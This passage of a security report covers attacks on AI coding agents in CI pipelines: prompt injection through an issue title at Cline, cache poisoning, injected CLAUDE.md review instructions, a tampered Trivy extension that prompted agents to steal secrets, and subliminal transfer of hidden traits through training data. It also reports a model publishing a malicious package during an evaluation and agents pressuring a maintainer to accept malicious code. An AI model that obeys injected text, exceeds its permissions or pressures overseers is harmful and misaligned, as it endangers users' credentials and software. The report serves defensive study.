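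In the example pipeline, agent C's job holds the release credential, so the attacker needs only the shell. The company could move publishing into a separate job without an agent, but the two jobs might still share a cache, where the CI service keeps files such as downloaded packages so that later jobs start faster. On GitHub, any workflow that runs on a project's main version can write to the project's cache, even one not set up to use caching. An attacker in agent C's job could leave altered files there for the publishing job to load and run, so the company's inventory needs a row for the cache.

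### The weakness in Cline's pipeline

Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers added a workflow in which Claude Opus 4.5 read each new issue and wrote a first response. Security researcher Adnan Khan found that anyone with a GitHub account could use this workflow to take over Cline's releases, and explained how in *Clinejection* (2026).

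The maintainers let any GitHub user start the workflow by opening an issue, inserted the issue's title directly into the prompt, and gave Claude a shell. They were otherwise careful. According to *Post-mortem* (Rizwan, 2026), Cline's own account of the incident, the workflow could read the repository and write to issues but could not change code. The only secret it could directly access was a key for Anthropic's service, so a list of each job's secrets would have made the workflow look fairly safe.

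An attacker could reach a release through the cache. Every night, another workflow built and published a test version of Cline, and it loaded installed packages from the cache to save time. Nobody can overwrite an existing cache entry, and the issue workflow had no permission to delete one. But since November 2025, GitHub has removed the least recently used entries as soon as a project's cache exceeds 10 GB. An attacker could fill the cache with junk until GitHub removed the genuine entries, then save altered packages under the same names. The nightly workflow would then run the attacker's code with access to the publishing tokens.

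Those tokens were meant for test versions, but they could also publish normal releases. The two extension marketplaces that Cline uses tie each token to a publisher rather than a single extension, and on npm the test and normal versions belonged to the same package.

### The disclosure and the unauthorised release

Khan reported the problem to Cline on 1 January 2026 and followed up three times, but received only a ticket number, so Khan published the findings on 9 February. Within 30 minutes, Cline had removed the vulnerable workflow and begun to replace its publishing tokens. It also stopped using the cache in its publishing workflows.

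One of the replacements failed because the maintainers deleted the wrong npm token and left the exposed one active. They checked npm's page for managing the organisation's tokens, which showed none, but that page did not list the exposed token. On 10 February, Khan received an anonymous email whose sender claimed to have working Cline credentials for npm and OpenVSX, one of the two marketplaces. Khan passed the warning on, and Cline replied the next day that it had replaced everything.

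At 11:26 UTC on 17 February, someone used the remaining token to publish cline@2.3.0, a new version of Cline's command-line program. The program was byte-for-byte identical to the previous version. The package's only addition was an install script that also installed OpenClaw, the agent platform that the AgentWorm researchers attacked. *Cline Supply Chain Attack Detected* (Likhith, 2026) reports that users downloaded the package about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours. Cline then released a clean version, marked the bad one as deprecated and revoked the right token. Its editor extensions were not affected.

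Probably fewer than 4,000 machines were affected, because mirrors and scanners account for some of the downloads. The Hacker News reports that Microsoft saw a small rise in OpenClaw installations that day, so some machines did install it.

Opinions differ on how serious this was. Likhith, of the security company StepSecurity, considers OpenClaw dangerous to install secretly because it can run commands and has a background service that survives a restart. Rizwan calls the payload benign. Henrik Plate of Endor Labs told The Hacker News that the overall impact was low because the script neither installed nor started the background service. That answers most of Likhith's concern about this release, but the same line in the script could have installed anything, so users were safe only because the intruder chose a harmless payload.

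A rule delaying installation of new versions by even one day would have protected a company here, because the release was available for only eight hours. StepSecurity's monitor flagged it after 14 minutes. Cline's automated workflow had published earlier versions with a provenance record, which links a package to the workflow run that built it. This release came from a user account and had no such record. An attacker who altered a release inside the genuine publishing workflow might not have left this clue.

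### What is known about the intruder

Most of the evidence about what somebody actually did comes from sources other than Khan, who described what an attacker could do. For *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, Bargury (2026) used an AI-assisted investigation tool and GH Archive to recover a deleted issue from Cline's repository. An account called `glthub-actions`, with a lowercase L in place of the first i, had opened the issue on 28 January, 12 days before Khan's disclosure. The issue's title contained an instruction for Claude to install a package from the account's copy of Cline. Bargury concludes that the account had copied the wording from a repository where Khan was testing the attack, and Khan confirmed that this repository had been public.

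| Step | What Khan showed | What is known of the intruder |
|---|---|---|
| Claude runs the attacker's command | It worked in every attempt on a copy of Cline's repository | An account opened an issue asking for this on 28 January |
| Altered cache files reach the nightly workflow | Khan did not test this on Cline but had used the technique in other disclosures | Nightly runs failed between 31 January and 3 February in a way typical of Khan's public tool for this attack |
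| The publishing tokens leak | Khan inferred this from the workflow files | An anonymous sender claimed on 10 February to have them |
| A new version goes out | Khan did not try this | Someone published cline@2.3.0 on 17 February |

The evidence does not show that one person took all four steps. Bargury attributes the whole attack to `glthub-actions` with high confidence, but could not recover the files containing its payload, which the account had deleted. Rizwan mentions only an unnamed third party. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* notes that nobody has publicly confirmed how the token was stolen.

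The injected issue title still probably led to the bad release, though this is not established. The nightly workflow held the token that later published that version, and Rizwan does not suggest another leak.

Bargury believes the intruder was a bug hunter. The account had probed a test repository belonging to the software company New Relic a day earlier, and Bargury says New Relic had set it up for people to find flaws in. The harmless payload also suggests a bug hunter, but publishing an unauthorised version to thousands of users goes far beyond an ordinary test.

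Khan and Rizwan both note that prompt injection, altered caches and stolen tokens were already well known. The agent made the first step, running code in the workflow, much easier. Without it, an attacker would have needed to contribute code, take over a maintainer's account or find another fault in the workflow. Rizwan compares Cline's configuration to giving every GitHub user a shell.

### The hackerbot-claw campaign

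Ten days after the Cline release, a GitHub account called hackerbot-claw began attacking the CI workflows of well-known open-source projects. It described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on Claude Opus 4.5. The account's activity log shows that it opened 16 pull requests and two issues between 27 February and 2 March (Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, 2026, *When an AI agent came knocking*).

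It is unclear how much the account did without a person. Cohen (2026), in *Hackerbot-Claw*, found signs of automation, such as an 11-second gap between copying a repository and uploading the first change. But the account's own workflows had been started manually ten times, over four working sessions. Cohen concludes that a person chose the targets and made the strategic decisions, while a language model wrote the payloads and opened the pull requests. An ordinary script could also explain the speed, and the main evidence that the account used Claude is its own description of itself.

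Most of the attacks exploited mistakes in the workflows and did not depend on a model following instructions. Some workflows ran code from a stranger's pull request with the project's own privileges. Others inserted the name of a branch or file into a shell command, so an attacker could run a command by putting it in the name. A person could have exploited these mistakes without any AI, and the defences are the same either way.

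The attack on ambient-code/platform was different because that project had Claude Code review its pull requests. The workflow had Claude first read CLAUDE.md, the project's instruction file, but took that file from the pull request under review, so a stranger could write the instructions Claude was supposed to trust. Sharma (2026) reports in *hackerbot-claw* that the attacking account replaced 109 lines of project documentation with instructions to change the README, commit the change and post a false approval.

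Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to follow the injected instructions. It began its review with a warning about them and recommended closing the pull request without merging it. Twelve minutes later, the account tried again with a version that resembled an ordinary review policy, and Claude refused that too. If a model wrote the instructions, as the account's description implies, this is a recorded case of one model's text being used to attack another.

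In addition to Claude's refusal, the workflow offered protection by letting Claude run only commands for viewing and commenting on pull requests and for listing issues. Even if Claude had obeyed, it could not have changed the README or committed anything. It could still have posted the false approval, which needed only a comment. For a reviewer such as agent B in the example pipeline, a false approval may be the most damaging action on the list.

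Two refusals are weak evidence that such attacks fail, because the changes requested in both versions had nothing to do with reviewing code. In Khan's tests, by contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 followed the command every time the text presented it as a routine setup step. Hamsen and colleagues describe two more refusals, by a Claude step that sorts issues for the software company Datadog, but warn that even recent models remain vulnerable to an attacker who can keep trying.

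### How many targets were successful

Published counts of successful attacks range from three to six. Sharma updated the report during the campaign, and it contains three different totals: at least four of seven targets in the opening, at least six in a later list, and five of seven in the summary. The individual results explain most of the difference.

| Target | Result | Strength of the evidence |
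|---|---|---|
| awesome-go | The attacker's code ran and sent out a token with write access | Confirmed by build logs |
| akri | The attacker's code ran | Confirmed by build logs |
| Trivy | The attacker used a stolen token to take over the repository | Confirmed by its owner, Aqua Security |
| datadog-iac-scanner | The attacker's code ran and pushed a harmless commit to a new branch | Confirmed by Datadog |
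| Microsoft's ai-discovery-agent | The attacker's code probably ran | A step that should take milliseconds took over two and a half minutes |
| RustPython | Part of the injected command ran, but the main payload did not | Shown by an error in the build log |
| ambient-code/platform | The AI reviewer refused | Shown by its published reviews |

The safest count is four confirmed successes and one probable one, Microsoft's project. Together these make five, and adding the partial result at RustPython makes six. Sharma does not explain the totals, so this is only the most likely reading. Cohen counts three confirmed cases, leaving out Datadog. InfoQ's *AI-Powered Bot Compromises GitHub Actions Workflows Across Microsoft, DataDog, and CNCF Projects* (2026) also gives five, but it includes RustPython, although Sharma says the payload there failed.

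Datadog's case also shows the limits of detection. Its AI-based scanner raised an alert 33 seconds after the first malicious pull request appeared, but the CI job had run the attacker's command at 17 seconds. That command failed, but a second pull request succeeded about 18 minutes later. The damage stayed small because Datadog's rules prevented the job from changing the main version or approving pull requests, and because the job held no important secrets.

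### The takeover of Trivy

Many companies run Trivy, a program that scans software for security flaws, in CI jobs that hold secrets. The attacker obtained a token that worked across Aqua Security's projects and used it to make the repository private and delete years of releases.

Sharma attributes the theft to a pull request that hackerbot-claw opened on 28 February. But a timeline from the project's audit logs, on Stephane Robert's blog, shows that someone was already using the stolen token at midday on 27 February. Another account had opened and closed a pull request earlier that day. The maintainers suspect that the same person ran both accounts, based on details such as the country code and the software used to connect.

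The attacker also published a tampered version of Trivy's extension for Visual Studio Code. When a developer opened a project, the extension looked for five AI coding tools, including Claude Code and Codex, and started any it found with permission checks turned off. It gave them a prompt of about 2,000 words that presented the theft of passwords and keys as a legally required investigation. A second version of the prompt told the agent to upload what it found to a new repository under the developer's own GitHub account, where the traffic would look normal.

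NVD's *CVE-2026-28353* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the extension as embedded malicious code. But the code only started the agents, and the theft depended on the agents obeying the prompt. Cohen found no public repositories of the kind specified in the second prompt, so there is no known case in which the prompt worked. Nobody may have installed that version, the agents may have refused, or the data may have left by another route.

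Aqua Security replaced its credentials on 1 March but missed some, as Cline had done, and the attacker kept access. According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), the attacker published a malicious version of Trivy itself on 19 March. The attacker also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels of the component that runs Trivy in GitHub workflows. Companies using those labels therefore ran the attacker's code without changing anything in their own files. The code collected secrets and then let the normal scan proceed.

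Aqua Security contained that attack in about three hours, but three days later it found that the attacker had regained access and published malicious Docker images. The malware contains the name of TeamPCP, a known criminal group, though Aqua Security warns that the name could be a false lead.

The March releases were part of an ordinary supply-chain attack. The attackers used stolen credentials to distribute conventional malware, and the attack didn't require an AI model to read or write anything. Companies that specified an exact commit instead of a version label were protected from the redirected labels.

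The Cline and Trivy cases suggest that after the example company replaces a credential, it should try to use the old one and confirm that the registry rejects it. Cline now requires such a check and has replaced its long-lived npm tokens with a system that identifies the publishing workflow.

### Miasma and configuration files that run code

The Miasma worm also attacked users of AI coding tools, but without trying to persuade a model. One part of the worm spread through package registries. SafeDep's *Miasma Worm Targets AI Coding Agents via GitHub Repos* describes another part, which went directly into source repositories. An attacker pushed a commit to the project mantine-datatable and four related repositories, with a title describing a routine dependency update. The commit changed no dependencies. It added a 4.3 MB file that launched the malware, and settings that would start it through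 Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor, Visual Studio Code or the project's test command. SafeDep found the same pattern in more than 120 repositories.

These tools' configuration files can contain shell commands. Some tools run the commands when a developer opens a project folder or starts an agent session, usually after asking once whether to trust the project. SafeDep's *Config Files That Run Code* notes that developers tend to say yes without reading the question, and that hardly anyone reviews the files.

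Miasma therefore belongs to the execution route, like the Claude Code flaw that Liu and colleagues cite. The software around the model runs the command, so a model that resists every injected instruction offers no protection. The hackerbot-claw attack on CLAUDE.md also used a project settings file, but it could work only if the model complied. When the example company reviews a pull request, it should treat a change to an agent's settings as a change to code that will run on every developer's machine.

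### Cases that began with the model

In the attacks on Cline, Trivy and mantine-datatable, someone outside the project was trying to gain access. In two other cases, a model took the harmful step. One of Anthropic's models published a malicious package on the real, public PyPI registry during a misconfigured evaluation. In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported that AI agents had pressed a maintainer to accept malicious code.

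Neither outcome shows why the model acted as it did. It may have had a general tendency to cause harm, or it may have pursued an assigned task in a way its developers did not expect.

To prevent such cases, the company would have to control which outside services the agent can reach, during tests as well as in normal work. Removing hidden comments or keeping strangers' text out of the prompt would not reliably prevent them, because an agent can take a harmful step without any injected text. It also doesn't need to steal a release credential to publish its own package, since anyone can publish on PyPI.

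Datadog's rules limited the damage partly because they required a person to approve code before it entered the main version. An agent can pressure a maintainer for that approval by arguing for its own change, so the maintainer needs evidence about the code that does not come from the agent that wrote it.

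## Checking new code for copied vulnerabilities

An agent can mistake a security flaw in existing code for the project's coding style and repeat it in new code, even when nobody has planted anything in the repository. This is vulnerability propagation, the imitation route in the example pipeline. Filters for hidden instructions or malware won't detect the flaw because it is neither. The flaw comes from a file the agent has just opened, rather than from a habit learned in training.

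### One flaw copied in OpenSC

In one test by Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol had to fill in a missing part of OpenSC, a smart-card library. The missing code builds a file path by adding two bytes to the end of a fixed-size array. If the array is already full, the code writes the bytes into memory used for something else, which can crash the program.

Another file in OpenSC, for a card called MyEID, does almost the same job. The agent received the same request in two versions of the repository, one where the MyEID code checked the length before adding the bytes and one where that check was missing. Both times, the agent found the MyEID code and copied its logic. An input designed to trigger the flaw crashed the new code only when the check was missing from the MyEID code.

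### The ETH Zurich experiments

Sun and colleagues at ETH Zurich ran two sets of tests like this one. Their main measure is the secure-pass rate, the share of all attempts that both work and resist every attack in the test, so safe code that doesn't work counts as a failure.

The first set has 96 tasks, made from 24 small web applications in four programming frameworks. The agent writes a new application in a folder next to up to five finished ones, which it doesn't need for the task. The finished applications are either all secure or all insecure, with the kinds of flaws the new application could also have. A third version has no finished applications. The researchers checked that each new application worked and then attacked it, for example by sending it database commands or file paths outside its folder. They tested Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and GLM 5.3, with three attempts per task.

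The second set has 20 pairs of tasks from five real C and C++ projects, including OpenSC and the video software FFmpeg. The researchers removed code at the site of a known memory flaw and described the missing function without mentioning the flaw. The two tasks in a pair differ only in whether similar code elsewhere is secure. An attempt passes if the project builds and an input known to trigger the flaw doesn't crash it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra also worked on these tasks, and each agent made five attempts.

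| Tasks | Comparison | Average change in secure-pass rate | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web applications | Insecure neighbours against none | −3.4 points | −2.1 to −4.5 |
| Web applications | Secure neighbours against none | +4.4 points | +1.4 to +9.0 |
| Web applications | Insecure neighbours against secure ones | −7.8 points | Up to −12.5 |
| C and C++ projects | Insecure similar code against secure | −35.4 points | −25.0 to −49.0 |

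These are percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol had the largest fall in the C and C++ projects, from 91.0% to 42.0%.

### Why the two settings differ so much

The two headline averages use different baselines. The 3.4-point figure compares insecure neighbouring code with no neighbouring code, while the 35.4-point figure compares it with secure code. The researchers could not remove the surrounding code from a real C project because the task depends on it. When secure code is the baseline for both, the web figure is 7.8 points, still less than a quarter of the C and C++ figure.

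Sun and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to how much the agent needs the existing code. In a C project, the agent has to read the surrounding code to learn how the missing part should work, but it can write a web application without opening the neighbouring folders.

Which tasks were selected probably matters too. The researchers kept only C and C++ flaws for which the repository had similar code elsewhere, and each score depends on that one flaw. A web application can also fail because of an ordinary bug or an unrelated weakness, regardless of the surrounding code. The 35.4 points therefore apply to tasks with a close example to copy, not to coding tasks in general. The sample is also small, with twenty pairs from five projects.

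### What prompts change

The effect was stronger when the prompt told agents to follow the repository's structure and style, which developers often want. In the C and C++ projects, the gap widened for all five agents, to between 39 and 55 points. In the web tasks, GLM 5.3's loss from insecure neighbours doubled to 9.0 points. The instruction also increased the benefit of secure neighbours.

Warning agents not to bring in bugs from existing code narrowed the C and C++ gap for every agent. In the web tasks, however, warned agents gained less from secure neighbouring code than agents told to follow the style. Sun and colleagues conclude that the warning makes agents rely less on existing code in general but doesn't help them tell safe code from unsafe code.

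A general reminder to follow good security practice helped in both settings. In the C and C++ projects, it raised GPT-5.6 Sol's secure-pass rate to 100% with secure examples but only to 68.0% with insecure ones. Across the five agents, gaps of 11 to 32 points remained after either the warning or the reminder.

### Agents often recognise the flaw afterwards

The researchers also took flawed C and C++ code that GLM 5.3, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra had written and asked each agent whether its own code contained any bugs. The agents identified the specific flaw in 69.9% of cases on average, ranging from 64.2% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 75.8% for GPT-6 Astra.

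In a separate copy of each conversation, the researchers asked the agent why it had written the code that way. In 76.5% of cases, it answered that it had followed another part of the project, which contained a similar flaw. A model's explanation of its own choice is weak evidence by itself, but these answers are consistent with the results of the paired tasks.

The agents rarely mentioned the flaw unless asked. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its vulnerable implementations, Claude Opus 5 did so in 5.9%, and the other three agents never did. A company that relies on the agent's closing message will therefore miss most flaws that the agent could have identified.

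The agents were asked the review question only about code already known to be flawed, so it is unknown how often they would report bugs in sound code. It is also unknown how often they would correctly repair a flaw after finding it.

### Flaws in comments and deleted edits

Flawed code can influence a model even if it never runs. Developers often disable old code by turning it into a comment. In *Comment Traps*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found such comments in 84.6% of 6,403 popular Python repositories. They removed 1,000 flawed snippets from real files, put each one back nearby as a comment, and had GitHub Copilot and Cursor fill in the missing code.

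The number of flawed completions rose by 21 to 25% on average, depending on the tool and model, and by up to 58% when the commented-out code was in the worst position. Flaws still increased when the researchers deleted half of each snippet, so the tools were not simply copying it. Telling the tools to ignore commented-out code reduced the number of flawed completions by at most 21.8%. The models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and only 207 of the 1,000 snippets contained security flaws. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models use commented-out code than they are evidence of today's security risk.

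Some code editors suggest a developer's next change based on a record of recent edits, which can include edits the developer has undone. In *Tab, Tab, Bug*, Lyu, Tang and colleagues (2026) typed a password or similar secret into a file, deleted it and triggered a suggestion. Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Trae and Zed suggested the deleted secret again in 36 of 40 tests. In a survey by the same researchers, only 12.3% of 269 respondents said they explicitly check such suggestions for security.

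### Context altered on purpose

An attacker can exploit the same tendency by changing what a model reads before it writes. *Context-Based Adversarial Attacks on AI Code Generators* (Del Orbe, Hastings and Vaidyan, 2026) reports 2,800 trials on four models. The prompts asked for Python and JavaScript code that could contain one of five common flaws, such as letting a user's input alter a database query. A quarter of the prompts were neutral. The others contained an insecure instruction in a comment, a hint such as "quick prototype, skip validation", or an example of vulnerable code.

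| Added text | CodeT5+ | CodeLlama | GPT-3.5-Turbo | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Insecure instruction | 20% | 20% | 100% | 80% |
| Hint | 20% | 0% | 40% | 10% |
| Vulnerable example | 20% | 20.4% | 75% | 10% |

The instruction tests whether a model does what it is told, while the example tests whether it copies what it is shown, which is closest to the ETH Zurich experiments. The distinction matters because GPT-4 usually followed the instruction but seldom copied the example.

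Attacks also succeeded more often when the added text was closer to the new code. The success rate was 62.1% when the text came 10 to 50 tokens before the new code, and 22.7% when it was at least 300 tokens away. No prompt was longer than 512 tokens, so distance may have a different effect in a large repository.

On average across the models, the share of vulnerable outputs rose from 3.5% to 37.4%. This average weights each model equally, although the two open models had many more trials. Weighted by trials, the share rose from 5.0% to about 31%, roughly sixfold instead of nearly elevenfold. Some of the published figures are also inconsistent. CodeT5+'s rate with altered context is 22.7% in one table but averages 12.2% across the five flaw types in another. The experiment shows that such attacks can work, but it is weak evidence of how often they would succeed now, partly because the models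 date from 2024 or earlier.

Del Orbe and colleagues built a detector that caught 89.1% of attacks in held-out data and falsely flagged 0.3% of harmless prompts. Part of it looks for wording such as "required" or "backward compatibility". An attacker who knew this could use different wording or none at all.

*NameTrap* (2026) describes an attack of that kind, in which one agent poisons code for another by changing only the names in it. The attacking agent picks names meant to suggest a particular flaw and tries them on a test model. It then publishes only the renamed code, which contains no instructions or vulnerable statements. The flaw first appears in the new code that a victim's agent writes after reading the names during a normal task.

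An earlier attack, *XOXO* (2025), also used changes that leave a program's behaviour the same. It exploited coding assistants that combine snippets from a project into one prompt without marking who wrote each part. A stranger's accepted contribution can therefore influence the model just as a maintainer's code does. Fixing the flaws in a repository would not stop either attack, so the company also has to test the code its agents produce.

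### A toy model of inherited flaws

Sun and colleagues studied a single step, in which an agent writes one piece of code. They warn that once a project accepts flawed code, the next agent can use it as an example. A simple model can illustrate what might happen over many steps.

Suppose each new piece of code copies one example from the previous generation. The new code is secure with probability 0.80 if the example was secure and 0.446 if it was insecure. If *x* is the secure share of one generation, the expected share in the next is

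*x*′ = 0.80*x* + 0.446(1 − *x*) = 0.446 + 0.354*x*

The share stops changing when *x*′ equals *x*, which happens at 0.446 / (1 − 0.354), or about 0.69.

| Generation | Secure share, starting with no flaws | Secure share, starting with only flawed code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 44.6% |
| 2 | 72.9% | 60.4% |
| 3 | 70.4% | 66.0% |
| 4 | 69.5% | 68.0% |

Each generation cuts the remaining distance to 69% by about two-thirds, so the starting point soon makes little difference. Inherited flaws do not build up without limit in this model, because agents sometimes write secure code after seeing an insecure example.

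Only the gap of 0.354 comes from the study. The 0.80 is an assumption, and a different value would change the final share. With GPT-5.6 Sol's measured rates of 0.91 and 0.42, the share settles at about 82%. The calculation leaves out the old code that stays in a real repository, which would slow the change. It also assumes that an agent reads only one example, although five neighbours had a stronger effect than one in the web tasks.

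The model suggests that a single clean-up will not last if agents keep writing code in the same way. If a review instead catches and fixes 70% of the flawed pieces before the company accepts them, the flawed share falls from 31% to about 7%. This is a fall of more than 70% because later agents also find fewer bad examples. The estimate is optimistic, since 70% is roughly the rate at which agents recognised their flaws, and recognising a flaw is easier than fixing it.

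### Four checks for new code

Suppose agent A's unpacking module still lacks its check on file names, and the example company now wants a module for another format.

The company should fix the old module before giving agent A the new task. It should also search for the same flaw wherever else the library writes files from an archive, and delete commented-out versions of the faulty code. If it did this afterwards, it would have one more module to repair.

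Next, the company should choose the example for the agent to copy, which it can do by having a person check one module and naming that module in the request. Telling the agent to match existing code is useful once that code is sound, but a general request to follow the project's style lets the agent choose its own example. A good example doesn't guarantee success, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed 9% of the C and C++ attempts even when it had secure code to copy.

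The third check is an exploit test, which attacks the new code in a container. For the unpacking module, the test opens an archive containing a file named `../../outside.txt` and fails if anything appears outside the target folder. Ordinary tests would probably pass, because the module unpacks normal archives correctly. Agent A should not be able to edit the exploit test, or it could weaken the test to make its code pass. Passing shows only that the module resists the attacks someone thought to include, so the company should add a test for each flaw it finds.

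Finally, the company should have agent B review the code separately, after agent A has finished. It should ask agent B directly about bugs, and agent B should not treat the same pattern in another module as a reason to approve the code. The agents in the study missed the flaw in about three of ten reviews, so the review can't replace the exploit test. If agent B finds a copied flaw, the company should trace it to the module agent A used as its example and fix that module too.

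## Judging generated code as training data

Fixing a flawed file does not correct a model that has already learned the flaw in training. Programmers have known of a similar problem with ordinary software tools since 1984.

### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's test

A compiler translates human-readable source code into the machine code a computer runs. Compilers are programs too, so developers usually compile a new version of a compiler with an older one. In *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (1984), Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how to hide a backdoor in this process.

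Thompson's method adds two pieces of code to a compiler. One recognises the source of the login program and makes the compiled version accept an extra, secret password. The other recognises the source of the compiler itself and puts both pieces into the compiled version. The attacker compiles this altered compiler once, then deletes both pieces from its source. Neither program's source now shows the attack, but anyone who compiles the compiler's source with the altered compiler gets another altered compiler.

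David A. Wheeler answered with a test in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2009). The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source with an unrelated compiler. The result should behave as the source specifies, although its machine code will look different. The tester then uses that result to compile the same source again. If the suspect compiler is clean, this second result should match it bit for bit. A mismatch means that the suspect contains something that does not come from its source, or that the build has some harmless variation, such as a date. The unrelated compiler can have other faults, as long as it does not contain the same trap.

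A model trained on another model's code can inherit a trait that nobody would find by reading the training data, much as a compiler can inherit a backdoor from the compiler used to build it. But a compiler backdoor is either present or absent, while training slightly adjusts billions of numbers (the model's weights) with each batch of examples. The first model therefore only shifts probabilities in the second, and data from other sources can dilute that shift.

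Wheeler's test has no exact counterpart for models, because there is no correct set of weights to compare with. A developer could have an unrelated model write a second dataset and train a second student on it, but the two students would have different weights even if both were harmless. The developer can only compare how the students behave on the questions chosen for testing.

### Subliminal learning

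In July 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in *Subliminal Learning* that a model can pass on a trait through data unrelated to that trait. *Nature* has since published the work, according to an editor's note on the Scientific American article *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*.

The best-known experiment used two copies of GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model. The researchers told one copy, the teacher, that it loved owls, and had it continue lists of random numbers. They discarded any answer that wasn't purely numbers in the requested format. They fine-tuned the other copy, the student, on 10,000 of the remaining answers. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller dataset.) The student was never told about owls.

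When asked for its favourite animal in 50 different ways, the student named the owl 12% of the time before this training and more than 60% of the time afterwards. Putting the same number lists in a model's prompt, without training on them, did not have this effect, so the effect is different from the copying an agent does when it reads a neighbouring file.

Preferences also passed through Python code, though less strongly than through numbers. The researchers removed code that mentioned the preference, first by searching for the word and then by having another model look for subtle references.

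A preference for owls is harmless, but the researchers also tested a teacher that earlier fine-tuning had made hostile. This teacher solved school mathematics problems step by step, and the researchers kept only the solutions with correct answers and no visible hostility. A student trained on these solutions gave harmful answers to unrelated questions almost 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of ordinary teachers.

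### Why a small training step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that helps explain the result. In the theorem, the teacher and student start with the same weights, θ₀, and one small training step gives the teacher its trait. That step changes the teacher's weights to θ₀ + ε*d*, where *d* is the direction of the change and ε is a small number.

Give both models any input. Their outputs now differ by about ε*Jd*, where *J* is a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

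Δ = ηε*J*ᵀ*Jd*

where η sets the size of the step. The part of this change that points in the teacher's direction is

*d* · Δ = ηε‖*Jd*‖²

A square cannot be negative, so whatever the input, the student moves towards the teacher or sideways, never away. If the square is positive and the step is small enough, the student also gets better at the task that gave the teacher its trait, although it has seen no data from that task.

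The effect depends on the teacher and student starting with the same weights. With different weights, the student's table *J* would be different and the square would no longer appear. In the experiments with number lists, Cloud and colleagues found that the effect mostly disappeared when teacher and student came from different base models.

The theorem covers a single tiny training step in which the student learns from the teacher's full outputs. It does not establish how much the student changes, or what happens over thousands of steps on sampled text. It also does not strictly apply to most of the experiments, because they give the teacher its trait through an instruction and leave its weights unchanged.

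### How the trait gets through

An early explanation, from Bau Lab's *It's Owl in the Numbers*, is that raising the probability of "owl" as a model's next token also raises the probability of certain numbers. The teacher therefore writes those numbers more often, and when the student learns to write them too, "owl" becomes more likely again. Later work by Schrodi and colleagues found that the trait still transferred when they left those numbers out. They traced it to a few positions in the text where teachers with different preferences would have produced different next tokens. Ignoring these positions during training removed the effect, but a developer can find them only by knowing which preferences to compare.

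Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, studied the models' activations, the long lists of numbers that represent text inside a model as it reads. They calculated the average difference that the instruction to love cats made to the teacher's activations. They used this difference as a steering vector, a list of the same length that is added to the activations to push the model towards some behaviour. When they added the vector without giving the instruction, the teacher produced data that transferred the preference. When they kept the instruction but removed the vector, the data transferred almost none of it.

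The student had learned a similar vector. Undoing the change along that vector removed more than half, but not all, of the student's new preference.

Blank and colleagues repeated the experiment with code. They discarded every sample that contained the word "cat", then had GPT-5.4-nano look for subtler references. The preference still passed to the student, and a single vector again accounted for most of it. A reviewer reading the remaining code would have had little chance of finding the preference.

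This account also predicts which traits will transfer. In tests with 16 animals, steering vectors could not make the model prefer four of them, and preferences for those four did not transfer either. The base model matters, on this account, because unrelated models represent the same concept differently. Vectors from Qwen and OLMo usually helped predict only the text of the model they came from. But vectors from each of two versions of OLMo 3 helped predict the other version's text, so a developer should treat models fine-tuned from the same base as related even if they have different names.

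In *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), students copied only a random selection of the values in the teacher's internal state. Students that copied 500 values ended up with a bias close to the teacher's, and the transfer mostly disappeared only when they copied a single value. The bias is therefore spread widely through the model. Random numbers and gibberish also transferred the bias better than medical text did, so experiments that use numbers as training data may overestimate the effect of more ordinary data.

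### The dispute over LoRA

Many developers fine-tune models with low-rank adaptation (LoRA), because changing every weight is expensive. LoRA leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to them. For a table of weights *W*₀, the new table is

*W* = *W*₀ + (α/*r*)*BA*

where *B* is tall and narrow with *r* columns, *A* is short and wide with *r* rows, and α sets the size of the correction. The number *r* is called the rank. A table of 3,584 by 3,584 weights has about 12.8 million numbers, but a correction of rank 8 needs only 57,344.

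Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that subliminal learning was strongest at middle ranks, weakened at very low and very high ranks, and vanished under full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights. If subliminal learning were only a by-product of LoRA, developers who train whole models would have little to worry about. Blank and colleagues also found no transfer of preferences under full fine-tuning. They added that transfer needs an adaptive optimiser, a training method that sets a separate step size for each weight, but Nief and colleagues disagreed.

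Other experiments contradict the claim about LoRA. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) gave the teacher its preference with a trained steering vector instead of an instruction. The preference then transferred under full fine-tuning, and with plain gradient descent, which uses one step size for all weights.

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) is the stronger reply because it used the original kind of teacher, and a steered teacher is an unusual source of training data. Nief and colleagues had trained every rank with the same learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, but low ranks need a higher rate. When Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate separately for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly. The results below are for Qwen2.5-7B students whose teacher had a strong preference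 for cats.

| How the student trained | Different examples | Result |
|---|---|---|
| LoRA, rank 1 | 25,800 | Named the cat as its favourite 87% of the time |
| All weights | 25,800 | Named the cat 3% of the time |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 10,000 | Barely learned the preference |
| LoRA, rank 256, with a penalty on large changes | 10,000 | Learned it at least about as well as rank 8 without a penalty |
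| All weights | 500,000 | Learned it strongly |

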